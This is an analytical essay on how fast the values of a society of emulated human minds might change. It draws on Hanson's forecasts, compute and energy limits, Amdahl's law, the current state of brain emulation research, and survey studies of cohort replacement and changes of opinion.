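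Holden Karnofsky had relied on a similar idea when he argued that this century may be the most important in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that argument. He calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says it had no detailed technical report behind it, only some informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-In* fills much of that gap, though nobody can test whether an institution would last a million years.

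An institution of this kind would preserve the values its founders held when they created it, and emulations might compete for many generations before anyone created one. Shulman fears that competition would push people to adopt any change to emulated minds that raised output, even if it also risked altering what those minds cared about. Earlier humans and emulations might see nothing of value in the population that eventually agreed to stop competing. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, so that a later world authority would start with values closer to human ones.

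A lock-in by emulations might also be short-lived. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon says that emulation is "not a stable resting point", though it may help people build safe artificial minds. If somebody built more capable minds, the copied police would have to control them or lose their position.

### Why old minds might have to step down

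Hanson expects turnover mainly because he thinks minds age even without bodies. Human workers are now most productive at around 40 to 50. He guesses that emulations would peak at a subjective age between 50 and a few centuries, then grow inflexible and have to end or slow down.

His reason, given in *More Than Death, Fear Decay*, is that adaptive systems such as firms, software and brains change their internal structure to suit their circumstances, and each change makes later changes harder. A chair or a car decays too, but its owner can replace the worn parts. Nobody knows how to do that easily for a mind or a large program, because what it has learned is spread through many connected parts.

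The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) doubts this idea, which he restated as "Hanson's law of computing". Under this law, any software system, including an advanced intelligence, becomes less flexible and more fragile over time. His counterexamples include the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, which programmers have patched for decades. He says Linux is now thousands of times more flexible than it was at first.

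Hanson answers in *Why Does Software Rot?* by separating a system's architecture from its content. Content is whatever people can add or alter without disturbing the rest. He thinks Linux has lasted because its basic design suited a stable problem, so programmers could keep adding content. When a new problem needs a different architecture, they usually have to start from scratch. He still held this view in 2025, when he explained in the podcast *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* why large programs inevitably rot.

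But Hanson's answer makes his own forecast less certain. By his figures, the emulated economy grows only about 28 per cent in 30 subjective years, so an emulated judge's work might change very little. The judge would have to learn new cases and statutes, which are content, but might seldom have to rethink what a court is for. Growing old would be unusually easy in a society that changed so slowly, and the judge might last longer than Hanson expects.

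Human evidence doesn't settle the matter, because human minds age in ageing bodies. A commenter on *Why Does Software Rot?* doubts that "rot" is needed to explain why old scientists resist new theories. Older scientists have less energy, worse sleep and poorer short-term memory. They have also spent their lives mastering the old theory, so they stand to lose if it is replaced. Emulators might be able to spare a mind the physical decline, but the judge would still have three centuries of expertise to protect, and being fully alert could make him better at blocking reform.

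Anyone who wanted to rule forever would face two kinds of decay. Lemire describes the more familiar kind, "bit rot", in which an unmaintained program stops being useful because everything around it has changed. A stored mind stays flexible but has this problem, since its knowledge of the world goes out of date. A mind that keeps working stays informed but, if Hanson is right, grows rigid. Updating the master copy every decade is an attempt to avoid both problems, and how well it works depends on how good the testing is.

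Hanson knows of one clear exception to decay. Some generalist species have stayed adaptable for a very long time, although the individual animals still age. He suspects that there is no easy trick behind this and that evolution has simply kept making large sacrifices to preserve adaptability. If emulations found a way to do the same for single minds, elders would not need to retire. Hanson had guessed that learning to redesign brains substantially would end the emulation era, but he adds that if a redesign must also prevent decay, the era could last longer than he first thought.

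Until then, Hanson expects copies of "fresh scans of young humans" to replace worn-out emulations after a few subjective centuries. He doesn't discuss the values these scans would bring with them. A 20-year-old human scanned in the second year of the era would have grown up in the election official's world. To the emulations she would seem to come from more than a thousand years ago, and she might well think it obvious that each person should have one vote. Her trainers might soon change her mind. But replacing old minds with fresh scans would keep bringing old human values back into the cities, so even if Hanson is right that minds must be replaced, their values need not change at the same rate.

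### A thousand ancestors

How long values last also depends on whose values they were. Hanson expects most emulations to descend from the thousand or so humans best suited to the work. In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2019) gives a separate reason to expect few originals, which is that scanning one brain and copying the result many times would probably take fewer resources than scanning many brains. If engineers then found a way to run that emulation more efficiently, they would only have to do the work once. So even if a million people could do a job equally well, copying just one of them might take fewer resources.

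Ten billion emulations descended from a thousand people would mean an average of ten million copies of each. A child gets only about half of her genes from each parent, and after ten generations an ancestor's expected share is about a thousandth. Copying involves no such dilution, so if one of the thousand were an engineer who despised committees, ten million copies could start work with the same attitude.

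Most people would have nothing comparable. If emulators picked a thousand people at random from 8 billion, the chance of picking anyone from a given county of 100,000 would be about 1 in 80. But they would choose deliberately, and would have little reason to look for someone good at running elections. The official's commitments could survive only through culture, meaning the laws, books and habits that emulations chose to keep, and the people she had persuaded.

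Her influence would depend greatly on whether she persuaded them before or after the scan. If one of the thousand grew up in her county and learned from her to care about equal votes, the scan would record that belief, and every new copy would start with it. After the scan, she would have to persuade the copies already at work, and then persuade their replacements.

Even a perfect archive would not hold the balance of opinion steady, because some originals would gain copies faster than others. Suppose, for example, that half of all emulations belong to clans that favour equal votes and half to clans that don't, and that the second group grows 5 per cent faster each month. After two years the first group would make up only 24 per cent of the population, even if nobody had changed their mind. To keep a population's values fixed, an authority would have to control how many copies each clan made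 as well as what each copy believed. Hanson thinks controlling reproduction on that scale is far beyond anything people can now manage, and he warns that partial limits would favour whoever was best at evading them.

### Fast elders and slow humans

If emulated elders did stay in power, the official might understand her successors better. An emulation restored from a scan made in the year she retired would be her contemporary and might remember the same elections and wars. Under rapid turnover, the people in charge two years later would be 67 generations removed from her contemporaries.

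Whether this helped her would depend on what the first few officials happened to believe. If they favoured equal votes, the rule could last as long as their institutions did. If they didn't, it would probably fail within the first few weeks and never be revived, whereas a society that kept changing its mind might return to it some day. They wouldn't need to ask her in either case. The longer a fast elder holds office, the less she can tell him about the job. She would lose her influence while he kept his, even if they agreed about almost everything.

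Young emulations would have the most reason to resent him, because they could work for a century without seeing him replaced. A lock-in that ended with the two-year era would have lasted 2,000 years for them, but only half of one of the four-year terms for which the official used to plan elections.

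## How fast an emulated society could run and change

A society of emulated minds running a thousand times faster than human minds might change a thousand times faster, or it might spend most of its 2,000 subjective years waiting for things that still happen at their old pace. Every view described so far assumes that the emulated cities could change a great deal before the election official died.

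### Money, heat and distance

Hanson's rule that a mind's cost rises in proportion to its speed also appears in Spigler's *The Temporal Singularity* (2018), a paper about societies of artificial minds living in simulated worlds. Spigler takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second as a mid-range estimate for one mind of human ability at human speed, so a mind at *k* = 1,000 would need 10¹⁹. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the supercomputer El Capitan at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, so one typical emulation would need nearly six such machines.

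Such a mind would, however, do a thousand years of work in a year. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a supercomputer, so the hardware would cost about $3.5 billion. Over five years of use, this comes to roughly $700,000 per subjective year before electricity, which is less than some lawyers earn. But nobody knows whether 10¹⁶ is right. Estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ because it is unclear how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. At 10¹⁸, the same year of work would cost $70 million.

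Heat also limits speed. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a computer as efficient as a brain would give off 20 kilowatts at *k* = 1,000, about as much as ten room heaters. Six El Capitans give off more than 170 megawatts. Even with the brain's efficiency, ten billion emulations at *k* = 1,000 would use about 200 terawatts, ten times as much power as humanity uses now. In Hanson's cities, pipes for cooling and transport take up about half the volume.

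Distance also limits how easily fast emulations could talk to each other. At *k* = 1,000, a twentieth of a subjective second lasts 50 microseconds of objective time, in which light covers 15 km. Emulations on opposite sides of a city 15 km wide could therefore talk almost as if they were in the same room. A question from London to New York would take about 19 subjective seconds to arrive, and the answer another 19. At a million times human speed, emulations would have to be within 15 metres of each other to keep the delay to a twentieth of a subjective second.

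A fast society must therefore be compact, which is hard when it doubles every month. If a single round city grew to the area of Russia in two years, it would be over 4,600 km wide. Its inhabitants would have to slow down to about three times human speed to experience a delay across it of only a twentieth of a second. They would more likely build upwards, or split into many compact cities with less communication between them. Hanson expects cultures to fragment when messages are slow relative to cultural change. The official might then see some cities drop equal votes while others kept them.

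The speed of light also limits how far apart the hardware for a single mind can be. Brain simulations typically update every neuron and synapse once per 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. At *k* = 1,000, each update must finish in a ten-millionth of a second, in which light travels only 30 metres. Hardware simulating neighbouring parts of the brain must therefore fit within that distance, though hardware simulating distant parts could be further apart, because signals between them take several milliseconds in a real brain.

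### Work that keeps its old pace

Mapping a brain involves both work that emulated minds could do faster and work limited by the speed of equipment. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a 2023 estimate for tracing all the wiring of a mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200–300 million. Checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Emulated proofreaders could check each image almost as soon as it appeared, but they would still wait about five years for the last one, a wait that would feel like 5,000 years at *k* = 1,000.

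They could buy 240 microscopes instead of 20 and finish in five months. A rich society can often speed up physical work by doing more of it at once, though someone has to make the extra microscopes. Other work is harder to divide. Builders usually allow concrete 28 days to reach its rated strength, which is 77 subjective years at *k* = 1,000. A new mine can take more than ten years to open. Adding patients to a medical trial doesn't shorten a five-year follow-up.

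Small machines would speed up some physical work. Hanson matches faster emulations with smaller robot bodies, about two millimetres tall at *k* = 1,000, because small limbs can move quickly enough to feel natural to a fast mind. Such bodies might assemble small parts very fast, but concrete would still take as long to set and ore would still have to travel as far to a smelter.

Biological people would be slow too. If the law gave the official 90 days to appeal a city's decision, the city would wait 246 subjective years to learn whether the decision stood, so its lawyers would probably want to shorten the period to an hour.

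### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that a share *p* of the time a process now takes goes on things that fast minds can speed up, such as thinking, talking and computing, and that the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table applies it at *k* = 1,000 and converts the result into years of change at the pace of a human society.

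| Share *p* that speeds up | Overall speed-up | Change in two years | Change in forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 years' worth | 80 years' worth |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.99 | 91 | 180 | 3,600 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 |

Even a little waiting greatly limits how much faster minds can speed up a process. If 1 per cent of the process stays slow, minds a thousand times faster speed it up only 91 times, and minds a million times faster speed it up just under 100 times. At *p* = 0.9, a two-year emulation era would bring the official only about 20 years' worth of change, which people already live through without much trouble. Over forty years, though, the same *p* would bring four centuries' worth.

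The formula also casts some doubt on monthly doubling, which is 180 times faster than today's growth. If faster thinking were the only cause, thinking would have to account for about 99.5 per cent of the time that growth now takes, which is hard to believe in an economy with so much mining and construction. But Hanson's estimate depends mainly on how fast factories can copy themselves, not on how fast anyone thinks.

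### Changes that need only minds

The official cares about a voting rule, which emulations could change without moving any physical objects. They live mostly in virtual reality, so they could argue about the rule, campaign, draft a replacement and vote there. Suppose a similar reform takes humans ten years, and 1 per cent of that time is waiting that can't be sped up, perhaps for biological people to reply to a consultation. Emulations would finish in about 40 days, including 37 days of waiting. If they skipped the consultation, they would need less than four days.

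Much of culture spreads by talk and example, including jokes, manners, religious doctrine, legal interpretation and ideas about who deserves respect. Languages kept changing through centuries of farming in which economies hardly grew, so some cultural change evidently needs little material progress.

Other changes did depend on physical work. Cheap contraception changed attitudes toward sex, but only after people had invented it, tested it on human bodies and built factories to make it. The rising wealth that Hanson credits for modern values also depended on physical production.

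So *p* is probably close to 1 for a change in procedure or fashion, and much lower for a change that depends on new technology or new wealth. The official's rule looks vulnerable either way, because emulations would have a reason to drop it as soon as people could be copied, and could do so without further invention.

Spigler makes the best case that slow physical work need not hold a fast society back for long. He suggests a cycle in which minds work at high speed inside a simulation, people or machines outside build prototypes and run experiments, and the results go back to the minds for the next round. If an experiment takes a month, minds at *k* = 1,000 have 83 subjective years to analyse the last one and choose the next. They could also plan the outside work in detail and divide it among many workers. Mathematics, computer science and philosophy might need little outside data.

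This would raise *p* by cutting the number of slow steps. If careful planning reduced thirty month-long experiments to three, a project would wait three months for results instead of two and a half years. But planning can't supply measurements nobody has made, and 83 years of thought about one month's data would surely bring diminishing returns. Spigler admits that a simulated society would always need the outside world for maintenance, upgrades, manufacturing and experimental data, and that this "may ultimately limit the maximum speedups". He thinks even low speeds would be valuable, but allows that computing power might do more good if it were used to run more minds or cleverer ones instead of faster ones. In that case the official would face a larger society but fewer generations of it.

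### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody has emulated a human brain at any speed. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve "emulation" for a model that reproduces both behaviour and its internal causes. A language model trained on the official's diary might imitate her style. If asked about a childhood memory she had never written down, it would probably make one up, while an emulation would either remember the real one or know that it didn't.

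The largest brain models are simulations in this sense. The Digital Twin Brain, one of them, has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 47.8 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors and was between 65 and 119 times slower than a living brain. At best, it would have taken more than two months to simulate one day. An earlier model of the human cerebellum, on Japan's K computer, ran 578 times slower than real time. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) reported a simulation that also had 86 billion neurons, with 100 trillion synapses, and ran on 11.2 million processor cores.

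To go from 65 times slower than a brain to 1,000 times faster, a simulation would have to speed up by a factor of 65,000. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing power has tripled while the speed of links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. A 65,000-fold speedup would take about 20 years at the first rate and about 66 at the second. They think that memory and links are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammals' brains. Larger clusters could shorten the wait, as could software that does its calculations only when a neuron fires, which might save several orders of magnitude, but simulating more biological detail would lengthen it.

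The models leave out a great deal. The Digital Twin Brain estimates its wiring from medical scans, which show bundles of fibres but not individual synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues base their hardware estimates on two kinds of model, and even the more detailed one omits neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits behave), glia (brain cells other than neurons), and the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. Without those lasting changes, a model cannot learn or change its views, however long it runs. We can therefore infer little from the hardware it needs about the hardware needed for a society that can revise its values.

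An emulation also has to match a particular person, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics*, a 2026 review of brain models, finds large simulations of individual neurons poorly suited to this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that even a perfect scan would be useless without the rules by which neurons compute. So far, researchers have mapped about one cubic millimetre of human cortex in enough detail to see synapses, and they had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells at the time of Zanichelli and colleagues' report.

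Small brain models already run faster than biology. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a standard model of a patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons, running 22.7 times faster than biology on four chips. Researchers have competed over this model for years, and *Constructive community race* (2025) lists an earlier result of 20 times. The speed would not carry over to a whole human brain, because the patch is simple enough to gain speed mostly from keeping its data close together, and a human brain has about a million times as many neurons.

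Some claims of speed compare one computer with another rather than with a living brain. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), a model of a fruit fly's brain ran 3 to 350 times faster on a brain-like chip than it did on conventional software.

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the report's summary, identifies experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It projects that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, could arrive within the decade, each costing in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human emulation would need an international coalition and more than $10 billion, and the summary places it "in about a decade or more". Mapping costs have fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm to about $100 for recent fish. At $100 per neuron,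 mapping the wiring of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The summary projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce that to roughly $86 billion.

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving bodies and brains for possible revival. On average, they gave a 62 per cent chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive someone who had been preserved by 2025. Nearly two-thirds expected emulation to arrive before rival methods. McKenzie and colleagues warn that people in this field are likely to be optimistic about it, and "ever" could mean centuries. Hanson guessed in 2016 that emulations would arrive within roughly a century. The present state of the field doesn't rule that out, but it gives no reason to expect *k* = 1,000 soon.

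### Why the growth would end before she did

If emulations arrived and their economy doubled every month, it could not keep up that pace for the rest of the official's life. Forty years of monthly doubling is 480 doublings, which would multiply the economy by about 10¹⁴⁴, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Energy would run short much sooner. If the ten billion emulations using 200 terawatts doubled their power use every month, then after ten months they would need more than all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and after 41 months they would need the entire output of the Sun. The nearest other star is over four light years away, too far to supply more energy in time. Making computers a thousand times more efficient would postpone the limit by only ten months. Even a billionfold gain would let growth continue for just under six years in all, and the official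 would be 51 when it stopped.

Hanson makes a similar point about ordinary growth. If today's rates lasted a million years, the economy would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰, which he considers physically impossible. He expects the emulation era to end after about ten doublings, and suggests that its successor might double in hours, in which case it would reach the same physical limits within weeks. Either way, a healthy woman of 45 could easily outlive the period of fast growth and spend decades beside a society that was hardly growing.

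How much change she saw in those decades would depend on what drives values. If values follow growth, six years of monthly doubling would bring about 1,000 years' worth of change at today's pace, and then the cities' values would settle. If values follow subjective time, the end of growth would make little difference, because minds at *k* = 1,000 would still live through a thousand years of argument and imitation in each of her years. The power supply would limit how many minds could run, but a smaller population could keep the same speed.

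### Measurements that would narrow the range

Engineers could learn much about the doubling time without any emulations. They could measure how long an automated factory, with its mines, power plants and suppliers, takes to make the parts for another like it, and find the slowest steps. If some essential step took a year no matter how many machines worked on it, monthly doubling would look very unlikely.

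Historians could estimate *p* for changes in values. For a reform such as votes for women, they could separate the years spent persuading and organising from the years spent waiting for a war, a new industry or a richer population. Whether *p* is 0.9 or 0.99 would matter more to the official than whether the minds run at 1,000 or a million times human speed.

Emulating an insect would help researchers estimate how much computation a mind needs. They could add biological details one at a time and see which ones improve the insect's behaviour, which might narrow the range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. The ZAPBench test already scores models on how well they predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons of a young zebrafish. A more useful test for this purpose would include learning and record speed relative to the living animal and energy per subjective second. At *k* = 1,000, an emulated fly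 could live through 60 days in 86 minutes, long enough to show whether small errors build up over a lifetime.

Spigler proposes simulating whole societies to study how they develop over very long periods. Researchers could cut one society off from outside data, supply another with new discoveries, and compare how far their values moved. To observe these societies, they would have to create populations of possibly conscious minds. Spigler warns that even at moderate speeds, people outside would struggle to follow events inside.

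## Whether values change because people are replaced

Nobody can yet run the simulated societies that Spigler proposes, but sociologists have studied the same questions in human populations for decades. They distinguish two ways a society's values can change. People can change their minds, or they can keep their opinions until they die and younger people with different opinions take their place. Sociologists call the second process "cohort replacement", where a cohort is everyone born around the same time.

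In 1972, the first year of the General Social Survey, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against marriage between people of different races. Thirty years later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Some of the supporters had changed their minds and others had died, but the totals alone cannot show how many were in each group.

Emulation could separate the effect of replacing people from the effect of people changing their minds. A city of emulated workers could run at a million times human speed without anyone leaving. If opinions changed only through replacement, the workers could still hold the views they started with, but if minds change with experience, their views could shift substantially.

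Suppose that the minds already in a society move by an average of *a* per subjective year on some scale of opinion. Replacing all of them takes *L* subjective years, and newcomers differ from the people they replace by an average of *d*. In one objective year, the society's average opinion then moves by about

*k*(*a* + *d*/*L*)

If nobody ever leaves, *L* is infinite and only *ka* remains. If newcomers think exactly as their predecessors did, *d* is zero, and replacement changes nothing however often it happens. This formula is a simplification and comes from none of the studies below, but those studies give some idea of how large each term is for humans.

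### How often adults change their minds

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested how well two explanations of why people change their survey answers fit American adults. If people keep updating their views, someone who gives a new answer should keep giving it. If people's dispositions settle early in life, a new answer reflects a passing mood or a mistake, and they should soon return to the old one. Telling these apart takes three interviews. If dispositions are settled, then among people who change their answer between the first two interviews, the third answer should match the first as often as it matches the second.

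They applied this test to 183 questions that the General Social Survey had put to the same people three times, at two-year intervals, between 2006 and 2014. One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it every time, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. At the third interview, 147 of them repeated their new answer, compared with the 129 or so expected if all the changes had been temporary. So only about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, showed signs of a lasting change of mind.

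Most questions gave even weaker signs. About 40 per cent of them showed no lasting change, and no more than 5 per cent of people seemed to have changed their minds for good on any question. On some questions, only younger adults changed. For example, people up to 30 shifted in how liberal or conservative they considered themselves, but older people did not.

If everybody's opinion moved in the same direction by the same amount, the test would miss it, because the calculation would absorb the change into the average.

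Longer studies find somewhat more change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used surveys that had followed some people for up to 36 years. A model in which each person follows a gradual trend best fitted the answers to 297 of 428 questions, while a model of settled dispositions best fitted 112. But Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, point out that the average change Lersch found was only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread.) From their own analysis of 609 questions from five countries, they concluded that change within a person is common but usually small.

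People can still change their attitudes in old age. Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler (2007) used 25 surveys taken between 1972 and 2004 and found significant attitude shifts within cohorts aged 60 and over.

Small changes could add up in minds that lived for a very long time. A two-year emulation era contains 200 subjective decades. An emulation whose values moved 0.07 standard deviations per decade, always in the same direction, would end up 14 standard deviations from where it started, far outside the range of human opinion. If the direction varied at random each decade, it would end up only about one standard deviation away, and the average of many such minds would hardly move. Human lives are too short to show which pattern is more realistic.

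Few emulations would run that long anyway. Hanson expects a career to last a century, and over that time steady drift in one direction would add up to 0.7 standard deviations. The drift could then build up further if the employer made the next worker from the mind at the end of that career, but it would start over if the employer went back to the original scan.

### An opinion that moved quickly

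Gay rights were the most striking exception to the stability that Kiley and Vaisey found. All six questions on the subject showed lasting change. Opinion on legalising marijuana had also shifted considerably in recent years, but they attribute most of that shift to replacement.

Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain* reports that 11.6 per cent of Americans supported same-sex marriage in 1988 and 59.2 per cent in 2016. *Increased Support for Same-sex Marriage in the US* (2020), a study of 13,483 adults, attributes the rise mainly to people of all ages changing their views at the same time.

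Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, divided a related shift over a longer period into the part due to people changing their minds and the part due to younger cohorts replacing older ones. The share of Americans who said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 per cent in 1973 to 58.3 per cent in 2018.

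Kranjac and Wagmiller estimated how acceptance varied with year of birth among people interviewed in the same year, and with year of interview among people born in the same year. To estimate the contribution of replacement, they multiplied the effect of birth year by the difference in average birth year between the 1973 and 2018 respondents. To estimate the contribution of people changing their minds, they multiplied the effect of interview year by the 45 years between the surveys. They attributed 27.2 percentage points, or 58 per cent of the rise, to people changing their minds and 17.4 points, or 37 per cent, to replacement. Their linear model does not explain the rest.

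Replacement raised acceptance fairly steadily throughout, while existing cohorts became more accepting in a burst. Between 1973 and 1991, replacement added 4.8 points, but existing cohorts became less accepting, which subtracted 4.6. Between 2002 and 2018, replacement added 8.2 points and people changing their minds added 21.

The split is less exact than it looks. The method cannot fully separate the effects of ageing from the other two, and the contribution of replacement falls by 46 per cent once Kranjac and Wagmiller adjust for changes in education, religious attendance and other population characteristics.

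Suppose emulated citizens nevertheless turned against equal votes at the average rates Kranjac and Wagmiller found. The table shows how long a shift of the same size would take at *k* = 1,000.

| What drives the change | Subjective time | Objective time |
|---|---|---|
| Both, as in the United States | 45 years | 16 days |
| Changed minds only | 77 years | 28 days |
| Replacement only, at the human pace | 120 years | 44 days |
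| Replacement only, at a third of the human pace | 361 years | 132 days |
| Neither | never | never |

In every row except the last, the election official would see the whole shift in less than five months. Sociologists have good reason to argue over whether replacement accounts for a third of the shift or most of it, but at this speed the answer makes little difference to her. She would keep her rule only if something prevented both replacement and changes of mind.

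Opinions rarely move as far as this one did. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that public attention is scarce, so only a few opinions can change so fast at once. Opinions about the official's rule would probably be among them, because copying would force every city to decide who counts as a voter, and people who had never thought about it would have to take a side.

### Copies instead of children

A society's values change as new generations replace old ones because children do not turn out exactly like their parents. In 1965, the political scientists M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi surveyed American high-school seniors and their parents. The correlation between parent and child, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, was 0.47 for party loyalty and ranged from 0.05 to 0.34 for four particular issues, including prayer in schools. Parents and children also share genes, neighbourhoods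 and churches, so not all of this modest resemblance comes from what parents teach.

What people absorb when young seems to matter outside politics too. In *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022) studied 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. For 54.7 per cent of the variation in writing associated with time, the author's year of birth was a better explanation than the year of publication. Authors changed how they wrote during their careers, but the pace of change fell steeply as they aged.

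A copy of an emulation would start from the age at which its original was scanned, rather than growing up in newer times as a child does. Apart from whatever the new copy picked up in training, replacing a worn-out copy with one from the same scan would bring *d* close to zero, much closer than parents have ever managed with their children.

People's age when they were scanned would therefore matter a great deal. If Kiley and Vaisey are right about young adults, an emulation scanned at 20 might take on the city's opinions during its first subjective decade, which would last less than four days. One scanned at 45 would probably arrive with more settled views and keep them. Edelmann and colleagues also found that American college graduates changed less than people without degrees. Most of the few hundred people employers wanted to copy would presumably be graduates, so their emulations might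 be more set in their views than the remaining humans.

This may not hold for emulations, because nobody knows why people's views settle. Ageing brains may play a part, but people may also have jobs, marriages and friends that give them little reason to reconsider, and becoming an emulation would disrupt almost anyone's job and friendships. A few opinions in Kiley and Vaisey's study changed more among older people than among the young, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Older people are more likely to face that decision, which suggests that a new situation can change people's views even late in life. Emulations would face many new situations in their first few subjective years.

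Employers could also push *d* far above anything in human history. Replacement never raised acceptance of same-sex relations by much more than half a point a year, because societies must wait for people to die and children to grow up. An employer who found that workers with little interest in elections got more done could end half the workforce and start copies of those workers in their place. If the replaced workers and their replacements held opposite views, opinion in the firm would move by 50 points overnight. Surveys of humans can't show how often this would happen, since it depends on what employers want and what the law allows.

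### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents die, not because anyone persuades them. If he was right, an emulated university whose professors never died might stop making progress. Economists have found a way to test part of his claim.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, identified 452 eminent American life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. They compared 3,076 small research fields in which these scientists had recently published with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists had lived. Relative to the comparison fields, the number of papers by a scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent after the death, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent.

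Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had worked in other fields. They worked on the field's usual problems but drew on newer ideas from elsewhere. Non-collaborators' contributions to papers that later ranked in the most-cited 1 per cent rose by 38 per cent.

The stars do not seem to have excluded outsiders deliberately. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award federal research grants, and three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. In the working-paper version, they conclude that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long".

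The study supports Planck less than its title suggests. Azoulay and colleagues review earlier studies, which found little support for the idea that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. A star's death also had little effect when the star was old. The newcomers did not publish more in total, because they wrote fewer papers in their previous fields. Keeping stars alive might therefore affect where new ideas appear more than how many there are.

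Emulated stars would usually retire to a slower speed instead of dying, and the study doesn't show whether that would open up a field. If a star retired to speed 10 and spent a week of its own time writing a reply, almost two years would pass for its former colleagues. They might stop waiting for its opinion, or its reputation might still deter them, especially if a university could pay to speed it up for an important dispute.

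Copying could make the problem worse than it is among humans. After a star scientist died, outsiders tended to enter the field less when the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held a large share of the field's funding, though some of these differences could be due to chance. An emulated star's closest allies could be copies of the star. If a hundred copies ran the laboratories, awarded the grants and edited the journals, outsiders would gain very little when one retired.

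Scientists can also use experiments to find out when they are wrong. If an emulated philosopher and her copies dominated the debate about equal votes, her opponents could not refute her with a measurement, so her influence might last longer than a biologist's would.

### Whether values keep pace with growth

All these studies measure change against people's ages or the calendar, whereas Hanson's premise is that values change faster when the economy grows faster. Nobody seems to have tested this premise over anything like the 100,000 years he has in mind, and regular opinion polls only began in the 1930s.

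Some evidence supports his view, including the new norms that came with farming and industry. The World Values Survey, which has questioned people in dozens of countries since 1981, also finds that people in richer countries tend to be more secular and to put more weight on self-expression. But this finding links values to how rich a country is, and a country could grow more secular as it grew richer without its values changing any faster in the years when its economy grew fastest.

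The premise itself does badly in a small test using Kranjac and Wagmiller's figures. Between 1973 and 1991 the American economy grew by nearly 3 per cent a year, or about 0.7 of a doubling in total, and acceptance of same-sex relations rose by 3.5 points, or 5 points per doubling. Between 2002 and 2018 the economy grew by about 2 per cent a year, or a little under half a doubling in total, and acceptance rose by about 27 points, or nearly 60 points per doubling.

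A wider set of opinions doesn't support the premise any better. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro studied American polls from 1935 to 1990 and, as Rosenfeld reports, found that the average answer to most questions stayed stable while the economy grew more than eightfold. But polls may understate change, because pollsters seldom repeat a question that no longer divides people. They stopped asking about interracial marriage once the answer had become obvious.

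*Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation in which Hanson argues that people could adapt even if the economy doubled every year. He says the same rate of change was more disruptive a century ago, because people were moving to cities and buying cars, while most change now happens out of sight. But if equal growth can disrupt people's lives by different amounts, it can presumably change their values by different amounts too.

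Cohort replacement is another difficulty for him. Growth has not made people die sooner, so it could speed up value change through replacement only by making each generation differ more from the one before. That may well have happened since 1700, when most children expected to live much as their parents did, but there are no surveys from that time to check this against.

None of this refutes Hanson's rule, which is meant to cover everything from foraging to emulation. Growth of 2 or 3 per cent a year is a narrow range in which to test it, and it could hold across eras while failing from one decade to the next. But this does mean that doublings are a poor unit for forecasting any particular value. For the official's voting rule, the earlier estimate that one year of monthly doubling would bring 180 years' worth of change could be ten times too high or too low.

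### Experiments that would separate the causes

Kiley and Vaisey could not observe how people formed their opinions before age 18, and they call for more surveys of children and adolescents. Researchers could also repeat the study of star scientists, looking at retirements instead of deaths. If outsiders entered a field just as readily when its star retired and moved away, emulated elders would only need to slow down.

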